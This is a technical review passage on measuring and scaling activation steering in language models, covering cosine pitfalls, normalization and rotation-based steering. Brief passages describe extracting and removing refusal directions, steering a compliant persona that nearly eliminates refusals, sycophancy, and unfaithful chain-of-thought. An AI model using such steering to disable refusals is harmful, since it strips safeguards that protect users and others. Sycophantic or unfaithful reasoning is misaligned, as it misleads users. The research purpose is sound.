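The last row is what happens when an outlier leaks into only one of two steering vectors for the same behaviour.

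### How few coordinates can decide the result

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured this effect in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early transformers with 768 coordinates and 12 layers. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and averaged each coordinate's term cᵢ over the pairs. These averages add up to the average cosine, so each one is that coordinate's contribution to it. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, the average cosines were 0.89 and 0.98, and a single coordinate supplied at least 99 percent of each. In XLNet's final layer, the leading coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

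A high average cosine does limited harm if the large coordinate has nearly the same value at every token. It then raises all cosines by a similar amount, and the other coordinates still determine which pairs are more alike. The ranking of pairs fails when the large coordinate varies between tokens. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the leading coordinates, recomputed the cosines and measured how much of the original variation the new ones explained. After they removed one coordinate, the new cosines explained 2.8 percent of the variation in XLNet's final layer and 4.6 percent in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82 percent after one removal and 23 percent after three.

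They conclude that one to five dimensions drive the variation in later layers. However, their published values for removing three and five dimensions are identical to three decimal places in every transformer layer they list. This may be an error, so the evidence is clearer for one to three dimensions.

The coordinate with the highest variance often responded to full stops and to the first position, where attention sinks form. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. Yet zeroing the dominant coordinates in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions. Cosine similarity in those layers therefore mostly reflects coordinates that the model barely uses there.

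As a remedy, Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They tested this by comparing the cosine similarity of word representations with human ratings of word similarity. Standardizing improved agreement in all models and layers except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet because it leaves the variance unchanged. Replacing each value with its rank helped everywhere, though often less than standardizing.

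They also tried removing the mean and the seven leading principal components, which worked well in most layers. This is risky for steering vectors, because the removed components can contain most of the direction under study. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports cosines of 0.92 to 0.99 between difference-of-means directions and the top principal component of the pooled hidden states in three models.

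For two difference vectors, with σᵢ as the standard deviation of coordinate i, the standardized cosine is

cos_std(u, v) = Σᵢ (uᵢvᵢ / σᵢ²) / √(Σᵢ uᵢ²/σᵢ² · Σᵢ vᵢ²/σᵢ²)

If the shared coordinate in the example has a standard deviation of 30 and all others have 1, the cosine falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

### The common mode in raw states and in differences

Raw hidden states would look alike even without extreme coordinates, because they share the common mode. Write each hidden state as m + x, where m is the common mode and x is what distinguishes that state. If the x parts of two states have length r and are orthogonal to each other and to m, then

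cos = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + r²)

If two hidden states have only the mean hidden state in common, their cosine is the mean's share of their squared length. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured this mean in the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2. Excluding the first 16 positions, its length was 33 to 44 percent of the average length of a hidden state from layer 2 to layer 28, so two otherwise unrelated states would have a cosine of about 0.11 to 0.19. In Pythia-160m, *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.362 between the centres of activation clusters, which fell to 0.002 after centring.

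The common mode is concentrated in outlier dimensions in some models but not in others. In Phi-2 it spreads over many coordinates, and its cosine with the direction of the massive activations is at most 0.27. Tuomi notes that in other models it concentrates on the coordinates that hold massive activations, citing work by Cao and colleagues on models with the Qwen3 architecture. In *Centered Ablation*, ten coordinates hold 88 percent of the mean vector's squared length in Gemma-2-9B, 35 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 13 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting those ten coordinates would therefore remove most of the common mode in Gemma but leave most of it in Llama, whereas centring works in both.

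The mean used for centring has to come from the right kind of text. In Phi-2, the cosine between the mean over prose and the mean over code was only 0.76 to 0.84. Centring can also improve an overall score for the wrong reason. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's representations of demographic groups with survey data and found that centring raised the correlation over all groups from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The overall gain came from putting the types on a common scale. Subtracting the mean in an analysis doesn't change the model, but removing that direction during a run can damage the model's predictions.

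Difference vectors avoid most of this problem, because subtraction largely cancels the common mode. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three modes of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The modes' mean hidden states had pairwise cosines of 0.990 to 0.996, while their deviation vectors, which leave out the shared content of the situation, had cosines of 0.63 to 0.87. Both measures ranked the three pairs in the same order, but the raw cosines were all so close to 1 that the modes looked identical.

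Difference vectors can still share a leaked outlier, which is how Reblitz-Richardson explains the similarity between the two moral directions in Qwen. Using the same neutral prompts as negatives for two unrelated behaviours can also make their directions look moderately similar. Suppose a, a′ and b are orthogonal vectors of equal length, where a and a′ represent the behaviours and b represents the neutral prompts. Then (a − b)·(a′ − b) = ‖b‖² and each difference has squared length 2‖b‖², so the cosine between the differences is 0.5.

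### What counts as a high cosine

Researchers often compare a cosine with what random vectors would give. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096. By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above the mean.

Random vectors are too lenient a baseline because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to the residual stream. For random vectors, a cosine of −0.1 would be a six-sigma event. When the researchers instead drew each vector independently from its layer's actual outputs, the opposition they were studying was typically only a three-sigma event.

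If two unrelated vectors follow the variation of the hidden states, their cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√P, where P is the participation ratio. For OLMo's ratio of 43, this is 0.15, roughly ten times the figure for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The approximation fails in Qwen and Llama, where P is close to 1, because unrelated vectors then lie almost on one line and often have cosines near 1 or −1. Even after standardizing, the standard deviation in the three models is 0.10 to 0.16, so a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable in any of them.

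An empirical null replaces this approximation with a direct measurement:

1. For each behaviour, pool the positive and negative prompts and assign the labels at random, keeping the set sizes.
2. Recompute both steering vectors at the same layers and token positions, with the same preprocessing.
3. Record their cosine and repeat about a thousand times.
4. Compare the absolute value of the real cosine with the 95th percentile of the absolute values from the shuffled data.

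*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applies label shuffling to steering effects. Vectors from the true labels produced an average gain of 0.124 on the target behaviour, while vectors from shuffled labels produced almost none. Each null distribution contained only 20 vectors, so its extreme percentiles are imprecise. Computing cosines requires no text generation, so thousands of shuffles are practical.

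Shuffling also erases any confound that separates the positive prompts from the negative ones, such as length or topic. Two vectors that share only a confound can therefore still be more similar than this null predicts. To detect this, the experimenter also needs to compare them with vectors for unrelated behaviours, built from prompts in the same format.

The cosine between two directions is also hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between separate estimates of the same direction, which is rarely 1. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compared emotion directions in a speech model that were built from separate halves of a group of ten speakers. The anger direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across the halves and 0.60 with the surprise direction. The two emotions' directions were therefore hardly distinguishable, although a cosine of 0.60 alone would suggest that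 they were related but distinct. About a third of the similarity between emotion directions built from all ten speakers came from the voices they shared.

The ceiling is higher with more data. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun found that vectors from 100 pairs of prompts had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference vector from 500 pairs for most behaviours. However, the 100 pairs were drawn from the same 500, so even pure noise would give a cosine of about √(100/500) ≈ 0.45. Comparing vectors computed from two separate halves of the data avoids this inflation.

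### Cosines in safety research

Cosines between raw hidden states can determine which direction an experimenter uses. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) chooses a refusal direction automatically, without reading the model's answers. It first selects the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity. It then tries each candidate direction, adding it on harmless prompts and removing it on harmful ones. It favours the direction that makes the altered harmless prompts most similar to harmful prompts, and the altered harmful prompts most similar to harmless ones.

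Cosine similarity between raw hidden states depends on the choice of origin, although it has been defended as requiring no origin-dependent frame. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding (3, 3) to both raises it to 0.96. The common mode is an added constant of this kind. Siu, Crispino and colleagues observed unusually high cosines in Gemma-2-27B-IT and suggested that a good refusal direction might be hard to extract there. A strong common mode could produce the same cosines even if the refusal direction were easy to extract. Their method still performed about as well as earlier ones, perhaps because it only has to rank candidates correctly within one model.

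Researchers also use cosines to argue that two behaviours have separate mechanisms. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) report that steering towards a compliant persona cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 97.4 to 1.6 percent. The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in that model and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhong and Li call this approximately orthogonal and conclude that steering towards the persona cannot suppress refusal by direct cancellation. For random vectors, though, these values would be more than 11 and 16 standard deviations from zero.

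The cosine alone cannot rule out cancellation, because the size of the shift along the refusal direction also depends on the length of the added vector. Zhong and Li added the persona vector at three times a reference length, so its component against refusal was about 0.54 reference lengths in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether similar directions have similar effects. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and tried to steer the models to acknowledge the cue in their written reasoning. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors built from three datasets and from all three combined had pairwise cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, at least 15 standard deviations above the random baseline, but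 Nguyen and colleagues describe the behavioural effect as null.

Acknowledgment rose by five percentage points on one dataset, so calling the result "null" is a little too strong. The combined vector also shares data with the other three, which have cosines of only 0.33 to 0.46 with one another. These vectors came from different layers, and their cosines were compared only with a random-vector baseline, so a common format or shared outliers could explain part of the agreement.

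Directions with a cosine near 0 can also have similar effects. In Gemma-3 12B, Nguyen and colleagues built steering vectors in two ways, by taking a difference of means and by optimizing the vector directly for the desired text. On one dataset, the cosines between the two kinds were at most 0.04 in absolute value. On another, where steering worked best, both kinds raised acknowledgment by 24 to 28 percentage points. This is possible because later blocks respond to particular combinations of coordinates. If a block's output depends on two coordinates only through their sum, then adding (1, 0) has the same effect on it as adding (0, 1), even though their cosine is 0.

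### The choice of inner product

More fundamentally, measuring a cosine requires the researcher to bring in an inner product, a rule for how much each coordinate and each combination of coordinates counts. An inner product has the form uᵀMv, where M is a matrix, and the ordinary cosine sets M to the identity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that neither adding a vector to a hidden state nor reading a feature from it with a linear probe requires an inner product.

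A steering vector v = (1, 1) and a probe with weights w = (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 1. If we express the first coordinate in units ten times smaller, the steering vector becomes (10, 1), and the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. Their dot product is still 2, so steering changes the probe's output by the same amount, but their cosine similarity drops to about 0.2. Yao and colleagues show that cosine similarity is unchanged only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. They criticize the common practice of comparing probes with steering vectors as if both were the same kind of object.

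How much cosine similarity misleads depends on where the vectors come from. In an attention head, one can multiply all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose without changing any attention scores. This can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines aren't properties of what the head computes. Fewer transformations leave the model's computation unchanged in the residual stream. In a model with RMSNorm, after folding the gains into the following weights, one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to compensate, but arbitrarily rescaling coordinates would alter the normalization. Rotation preserves ordinary cosine similarity, which gives that measure some justification in the residual stream, but rotation can change cosines computed after standardizing each coordinate.

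Yao and colleagues accept that an experimenter studying a single trained model can treat its geometry as a fact about that model, but they ask for evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs before anyone generalizes from it.

The main alternatives replace the identity matrix with something else. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states.

| Measure | M | Cost |
|---|---|---|
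| Standardized cosine | 1/σᵢ² on the diagonal | depends on the coordinate axes and the reference text |
| Whitened cosine | Σ⁻¹ | needs many samples and amplifies noise in directions with little variance |
| Covariance-weighted cosine | Σ | gives most weight to high-variance directions |
| Causal inner product | chosen to make separable concepts orthogonal | requires an assumption about which concepts are separable |

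Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. It accounts for correlations between coordinates, which standardizing ignores, but it requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has about 3.3 million distinct entries for a model with 2,560 coordinates. Tuomi estimated one from 8,868 token positions in Phi-2 and tested whitening on two versions of the common mode that should be similar. At the weakest regularization, the whitened cosine ranked an unrelated attention-sink direction above the correct match in two layers, so Tuomi discarded the method.

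Covariance weighting, which Tuomi takes from Ying and colleagues, instead emphasizes directions in which the data vary. It suits probes, because the weighted cosine of two probes equals the correlation between their outputs. The scores depend heavily on the choice of covariance. With the covariance of the normalized MLP inputs, 95 percent of random pairs scored below 0.11. With the covariance of the raw residual stream, the 95th percentile was 0.52 to 0.73, and the measure no longer distinguished the candidate directions.

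The causal inner product, proposed by Park and colleagues, makes two concepts orthogonal if they are causally separable, meaning that one can change without the other. For example, the language of a text can change without its subject. Orthogonality between such concepts is therefore partly built into the measure. Yao and colleagues cite an objection by Golechha and colleagues that near-orthogonality arises easily in high-dimensional spaces and that whitening can produce it. So finding that separable concepts are orthogonal under this inner product is weak evidence that the model learned to represent them separately.

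## What does a steering coefficient mean once the model normalizes its activations?

The relevant cosine during steering is between the steering direction and the hidden state being steered. Adding a vector raises this cosine by an amount that depends on both the coefficient and the length of the hidden state.

### From coefficient to angle

Let the hidden state h have norm r, let s be a steering direction of length one, and let c be the cosine between them. The experimenter adds a vector of length a along s, so a is the same as α‖v‖. The component of h along s rises from cr to cr + a, and the squared norm becomes

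‖h + as‖² = r² + 2acr + a²

Dividing the new component by the new norm gives the new cosine:

(cr + a) / √(r² + 2acr + a²)

If h is perpendicular to s, then c = 0 and steering turns the hidden state by arctan(a/r). Adding a vector of length 10 turns a hidden state of norm 100 by 5.7 degrees and one of norm 400 by 1.4 degrees. Because the next block receives only the normalized copy, the immediate effect depends on this angle and not on the coefficient alone.

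| Relative strength a/r | Turn when c = 0 | Original content left after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.4° | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 11.3° | 98% |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 89% |
| 1 | 45° | 71% |
| 3 | 71.6° | 32% |
| 10 | 84.3° | 10% |

At low strengths, doubling the coefficient roughly doubles the angle by which the hidden state turns. Above a relative strength of about 1, each further increase turns it less, and the angle never reaches 90 degrees. Normalization holds the total length constant, so a larger share for the steering vector leaves less for everything else the hidden state contained, as the last column shows.

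How far a hidden state turns also depends on its starting cosine with s. With r = 100 and a = 10, a hidden state whose cosine is already 0.9 turns by only 2.3 degrees. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, use the same quantities to explain why one coefficient has different effects on different tokens. They measured how much the norm of the last prompt token varied between texts in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The norm varied relatively little in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models, but much more in Gemma, which they attribute to where Gemma places its normalization.

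An experimenter can also choose the final cosine γ first and solve for the length. Adding a vector along s leaves the perpendicular part of h, which has length r√(1 − c²), unchanged. The required length is therefore

a = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

For c = 0 and γ = 0.5, the coefficient is 58 at a norm of 100 and 231 at a norm of 400. Aparin and Gaintseva test a method of this kind that computes a new coefficient for every token, along with others that also restore the original norm.

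### Norms grow with depth

The norm of a typical hidden state grows as the state passes through the model. In 2023, researchers found that the norm in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, grew by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to almost a fivefold increase. If adding a vector of length 10 turns a hidden state by 5.7 degrees at layer 5, adding the same vector at layer 41 would turn the hidden state there by about 1.2 degrees.

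Newer models show similar growth, though the amount varies. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that norms rose by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed. The Qwen figure probably doesn't cover the model's whole depth, because norms grew by a factor of 1.326 per layer, which compounds to 4.4 after about five of its 36 layers. In some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, norms fall in the later layers.

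*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for why norms grow. Suppose each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so after L layers the residual stream has a norm of about √L. After 36 layers the norm is about 6, and another layer needs an output of about that size to overwrite the stream's contents. Training therefore favours larger outputs in later layers, which make the stream grow faster. For the norm to grow by 4.5 percent per layer, an update at a right angle to the stream has to be about 30 percent as long as the stream.

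*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that norms also grow with model size, which makes raw coefficients hard to compare between models. Part of this growth comes from the number of coordinates, d. If the typical entry stays the same size, the norm grows with √d, so a model with 8,192 coordinates has hidden states twice as long as one with 2,048. A fixed coefficient then has half the relative strength in the larger model, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that larger models are harder to steer.

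### The gain and the fate of an early vector

The angle formula describes the hidden state before the gains act on it. After steering, coordinate i of the next block's input is

gᵢ · √d · (hᵢ + asᵢ) / ‖h + as‖

The gains g multiply the steering vector s coordinate by coordinate, so the vector's contribution points along their product rather than along s. For example, if s = (0.6, 0.8) and the gains are 2 and 0.5, the contribution to the block's input is proportional to (1.2, 0.4), which is 26 percent longer than s and points 35 degrees away from it. Swapping the gains makes the contribution proportional to (0.3, 1.6), which is 63 percent longer than s. Two steering vectors that turn the raw hidden state by the same angle can therefore differ in strength after the gains are applied.

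Every normalization step has its own gains. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that in LLaMA-2 7B both the size and the direction of the gain vector change with depth, so successive blocks receive differently weighted versions of the same steering vector. Larger gains in later layers don't offset the growing norm of the hidden state, because they multiply the steering vector and the rest of the hidden state alike.

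A vector added in an early layer stays in the residual stream at full length, since blocks only add to the stream, but its share of the stream shrinks as the norm grows. If the norm rises from 100 to 488, as the growth in GPT-2 XL would imply, a vector of length 10 falls from 10 percent of the norm to 2 percent. The rate of this dilution can vary with depth, because a layer's contribution lengthens the stream more when it points along the stream than when it is perpendicular and the same size. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream changes abruptly at the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

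Steering can still affect behaviour after the vector has been diluted. The altered state changes the output of early blocks, and that change can be much larger than the vector itself. Later blocks can then strengthen or counteract the effect. The angle therefore predicts only what the next block receives, while the final effect also depends on how the remaining blocks respond.

### A theory of steering strength

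In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse how a model's predictions change as the steering coefficient grows. They begin with a simplified model without attention or normalization. The model stores one vector hⱼ for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every next token. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely to follow a context from its own concept than a context from another concept. They also assume that the trained model's predicted probabilities exactly match those in the data.

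The steering vector is a difference of means between contexts that belong to the target concept and contexts that do not. Because W acts linearly, adding α times this vector raises the score of token z by αM(z), up to a constant shared by all tokens. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. The steered probability is

p(z | α) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

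where the sum runs over all tokens z′. Its rate of change is

dp/dα = p(z | α) · (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average of M under the current probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its own M exceeds this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising. It eventually overtakes all but the highest values, and from that point the token becomes less likely.

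For example, suppose an experimenter steers towards cruelty in a model with only three tokens in its vocabulary, and "murderous", "cruel" and "the" have M values of 2, 1 and 0.

| α | "murderous" | "cruel" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 2 | 26% | 31% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 1% |

The probability of "cruel" peaks at about 32 percent near α = 2.25 and then declines, even though the word belongs to the target concept. Only the tokens with the highest M become steadily more likely as α increases, and only those with the lowest M become steadily less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it. There can therefore be a useful range of α in which the concept is prominent but probability is still spread over many words. The combined probability of the target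 concept's tokens rises along an S-shaped curve, even while some of them become less likely.

For small α, the rise in cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, is proportional to α²:

ΔCE ≈ ½ α² · (average variance of M over contexts)

Halving a small coefficient therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This follows almost directly from the assumption of perfect training. If the unsteered model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its data, any change in its predictions can only make it worse. A real model is not exactly at that minimum, and steering could even lower cross-entropy on text that shows the target behaviour.

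### Why very large coefficients stop mattering

In the simplified model, scores grow without limit as α increases, and all probability ends up on the tokens with the highest M. Normalization prevents this in a transformer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proof tracks the hidden state from the steered layer to the last one:

final state = h + αv + R(α)

R(α) is the sum of the later blocks' outputs. Each block takes a normalized input, whose length can't exceed √d times the largest gain, however large α becomes. An attention block averages value vectors computed from such inputs, and an MLP block applies a fixed continuous function to them, so their outputs are also bounded. Because there are finitely many blocks, the length of R(α) stays below a fixed limit while αv grows indefinitely.

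At very large α, the final state points almost exactly along v. The last normalization removes its length, and the scores approach

W · Norm(v)

for positive coefficients and W · Norm(−v) for negative ones. The prompt no longer appears in the formula. The model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the input, and further increases in α change nothing. With the older LayerNorm, the proof also requires that the entries of v are not all equal, because LayerNorm subtracts their mean.

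The proof doesn't establish how large α has to be, but we can estimate it from the angle formula. Suppose h + R(α) has a norm of 500 and is at a right angle to v. If αv also has a norm of 500, the final state is 45 degrees from v. If αv has a norm of 5,000, the angle is 5.7 degrees and the prompt has little influence left.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered towards twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics, usually at a middle layer and at every token of the prompt. They computed each steering vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 other texts, which the model generated from an empty prompt in the main experiments.

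The results for individual tokens matched the theory well. Most of the tokens they tracked rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. At α = 200, the most likely tokens included "horrifying" and "terror" for evil, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. They chose which tokens to track by taking the most likely ones at α = 200, so the plots do not represent the whole vocabulary. M predicted which tokens would dominate when they steered at the final layer, but not when they steered at intermediate layers. The rise-and-fall pattern therefore holds in real models more reliably than the formula behind it.

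Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at large coefficients, as predicted. The evidence for the S-shaped concept curve is weaker. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether 32 completions for each of 12 prompts expressed the concept. It could accept any related word even if the text made no sense, so a high concept score doesn't show that the text was usable. Some curves dipped before rising again. In one such case, the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter instruction removed most of the early rise. In others, the output became mostly punctuation.

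### Raw units, unit vectors and relative strength

A coefficient means little unless you know how the steering vector was scaled. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly stopped at a coefficient of 200 with their original vectors, but went up to 2,000 in one set of experiments where they rescaled the vectors to length one.

Activation addition (Turner et al., 2023) multiplies the difference between the hidden states of two contrasting prompts by a coefficient. Contrastive activation addition (Rimsky et al., 2024) averages the differences over many pairs. Both usually keep the vector's original length before applying the coefficient, but averaging shortens the vector when the differences point in different directions. If averaging halves the length, the same coefficient adds half as much as it would in activation addition.

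| Convention | Vector added | What a fixed coefficient holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | αv | multiple of the measured contrast |
| Equal lengths within a layer | αm · v/‖v‖ | length across behaviours at that layer |
| Unit vector | α · v/‖v‖ | length across behaviours, layers and models |
| Relative to the layer's mean norm | k · r̄ · v/‖v‖ | average relative strength |
| Relative to each token's norm | k · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖ | relative strength at every token |

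In the table, m is the mean norm of the steering vectors at one layer, r̄ is the mean norm of the hidden states at that layer, and k is the chosen relative strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses the second convention for its experiments and also reports the relative strength |α|m/r̄ so that readers can compare layers and models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* scales the vector by the norm at the steered layer, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales it by the norm of each steered token.

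When the added vector is k times as long as the hidden state, r cancels from the angle formula and the new cosine is

(c + k) / √(1 + 2ck + k²)

Hidden states that start with the same cosine similarity to the steering vector then rotate by the same angle, whatever their length. This includes the hidden states of sink tokens, which receive a far longer steering vector than other tokens do.

Using the layer's mean norm carries a different risk, because a single sink token can inflate the mean. In LLaMA2-13B the starting token has a norm of about 1,486, while an ordinary token whose entries all have magnitude 0.4 has a norm of about 29. The mean over a 20-token prompt is then about 101. A nominal relative strength of 0.2 therefore adds a vector of length 20, which is 0.7 times the ordinary token's norm. This turns the ordinary token's activation by about 35 degrees instead of 11. Using the median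 norm, or a mean that excludes sink tokens, avoids this error.

Relative strength also has no natural unit, and k = 1, which adds a vector as long as the hidden state, may be too strong a starting point. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotional steering in a vision-language model, reported mean hidden-state norms of about 244 to 391 at layers 22 to 24, while the difference-of-means vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. A vector added at k = 1 would have been about seven times any contrast in the data, and the researchers expected incoherent text. In this model the measured contrast corresponds to a relative strength of about 0.14, or a turn of roughly 8 degrees. The main advantage of the raw convention is that α = 1 equals exactly this contrast. A useful report would therefore give both the relative strength and the multiple of the measured contrast.

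### How well does relative strength predict the effect?

Across steering settings in four models, *How Far Can You Steer?* found a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the loss of accuracy in predicting Wikipedia text. The paper does not report the same correlation for the raw coefficient, so it is unclear how much the rescaling helps predict this loss.

Relative strength was a poorer guide to behaviour, because the effect also depends on the vector's direction and the depth at which it is applied. Random vectors of the same length barely changed the target behaviour. A separate test steered one behaviour at a relative strength of 0.20 and measured the effect on another. At 42 percent of the model's depth, the probability of the relevant answer changed by about 0.036 on average, roughly two to six times the change at the six other depths tested (0.006 to 0.016).

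A result in *Look Before You Steer* (2026) also shows the limits of explanations based on norms. When steered at layer 24, a 2-billion-parameter model stopped producing coherent text. The hidden-state norm there was about 188, compared with about 75 at layer 22. The paper attributes the collapse to a force about 2.5 times greater at the later layer, because the norm scales the effect of each coefficient. But if the coefficients multiply the norm in this way, the steering vector and the hidden state are both 2.5 times longer, so the vector turns the state by the same angle at both layers. The greater length then can't explain the collapse by itself. Layer 24 is at 92 percent of the model's depth, and the collapse may be better explained by how few blocks remain to process the altered state.

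No formula yet gives the right coefficient in advance, so experimenters have to search for it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest coefficient at which the output still depends on the prompt, then choosing the best value below it that keeps the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit. *How Far Can You Steer?* applied a similar rule to 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, with accuracy on three benchmarks as the constraint. With a permitted loss of one percentage point, the rule gave a coefficient of zero in 32 cases. Of the other 24, 23 still changed the behaviour on new data, but only 9 passed the same accuracy test on new questions. With a permitted loss of three points, 40 of 55 nonzero settings passed both tests. A setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the limit, so some failures at the strictest limit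 may reflect statistical uncertainty.

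## Should steering keep the length of the activation unchanged?

Adding a vector to a hidden state changes both its direction and its norm. The next block discards the norm, so several researchers have proposed methods that rotate the hidden state without changing its norm.

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) argue for keeping the activation's length unchanged, partly because of RMSNorm and partly because norms grow with depth. Given that growth, a steering coefficient means different things at different layers, while an angle means the same at all of them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the normalized states of harmful and harmless prompts pointed opposite ways along the refusal direction, which suggests that the activation's direction encodes the concept. They conclude that rotation is the principled way to steer.

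This is a good reason to measure steering by angle, but it does little to justify preserving the norm. If the norm doesn't affect what the next block computes, changing it does no harm there, so a reason to preserve it has to come from another part of the computation.

### Three ways to turn a hidden state

Angular Steering turns hidden states within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is the steering direction. The other, b₂, comes from the main way in which the steering direction varies across layers, after removing any overlap with b₁. Write p for the part of the hidden state h that lies in this plane. To turn p to a target angle θ, the method computes

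h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Suppose p has coordinates (3, 4) and the rest of h has length 12, so the norm of h is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. A target angle of zero moves p to (5, 0), and the norm of h is still √(25 + 144) = 13. The cosine between h and b₁ is now 5/13 ≈ 0.38. No angle can raise it further, because the method doesn't change the part of h outside the plane.

Vu and Nguyen edit the normalized copy that each block reads, so the residual stream itself keeps its unsteered content. The copy's length matters because no further normalization cancels a change to it. Doubling the input of an attention block would roughly double every query and key, and so quadruple the attention scores. This reason for preserving the norm doesn't apply to edits of the residual stream.

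Spherical steering, which You and colleagues proposed in 2026, drops the fixed plane. It turns each hidden state directly towards the steering direction s until their cosine reaches a target γ. With r as the original norm and w as the unit vector along the part of h perpendicular to s, the formula that Aparin and Gaintseva give is

h′ = r (γs + √(1 − γ²) w)

Renormalized addition is simpler. It adds the vector as usual and then rescales the result to the original norm:

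h′ = r (h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖

The rescaling doesn't affect the direction, so tokens still turn by different angles under a single coefficient.

### Does a common implementation of rotation change the norm?

Keeping the norm does not guarantee readable text. When Vu and Nguyen rotated the states of all tokens to the target angle, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherently at every angle. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B became incoherent over a wide range of angles and answered English prompts with refusal phrases in other languages. An adaptive variant, which rotates only states with a positive component along b₁, kept perplexity lower and steadier. Vu and Nguyen suspect that several features are entangled in the same plane in small models.

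Dang and Ngo (2026) offer another explanation in *Selective Steering*. They claim that the text collapses because the target-angle formula above does not preserve the norm. Their proof sets θ to zero, shows that the output generally differs from h, and concludes that its norm differs too. This doesn't follow, because a vector can change without its norm changing. In the example above, the formula moved (3, 4) to (5, 0) and left the norm at 13. The formula preserves the norm whenever b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular and of length one, and both papers construct them that way.

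Dang and Ngo's alternative rotates every state by a fixed angle instead of to a fixed angle. Both methods preserve the norm, but rotating to a fixed angle erases differences in direction within the plane. For example, rotating (3, 4) and (4, 3) to an angle of zero sends both to (5, 0), while rotating them by 90 degrees sends them to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4).

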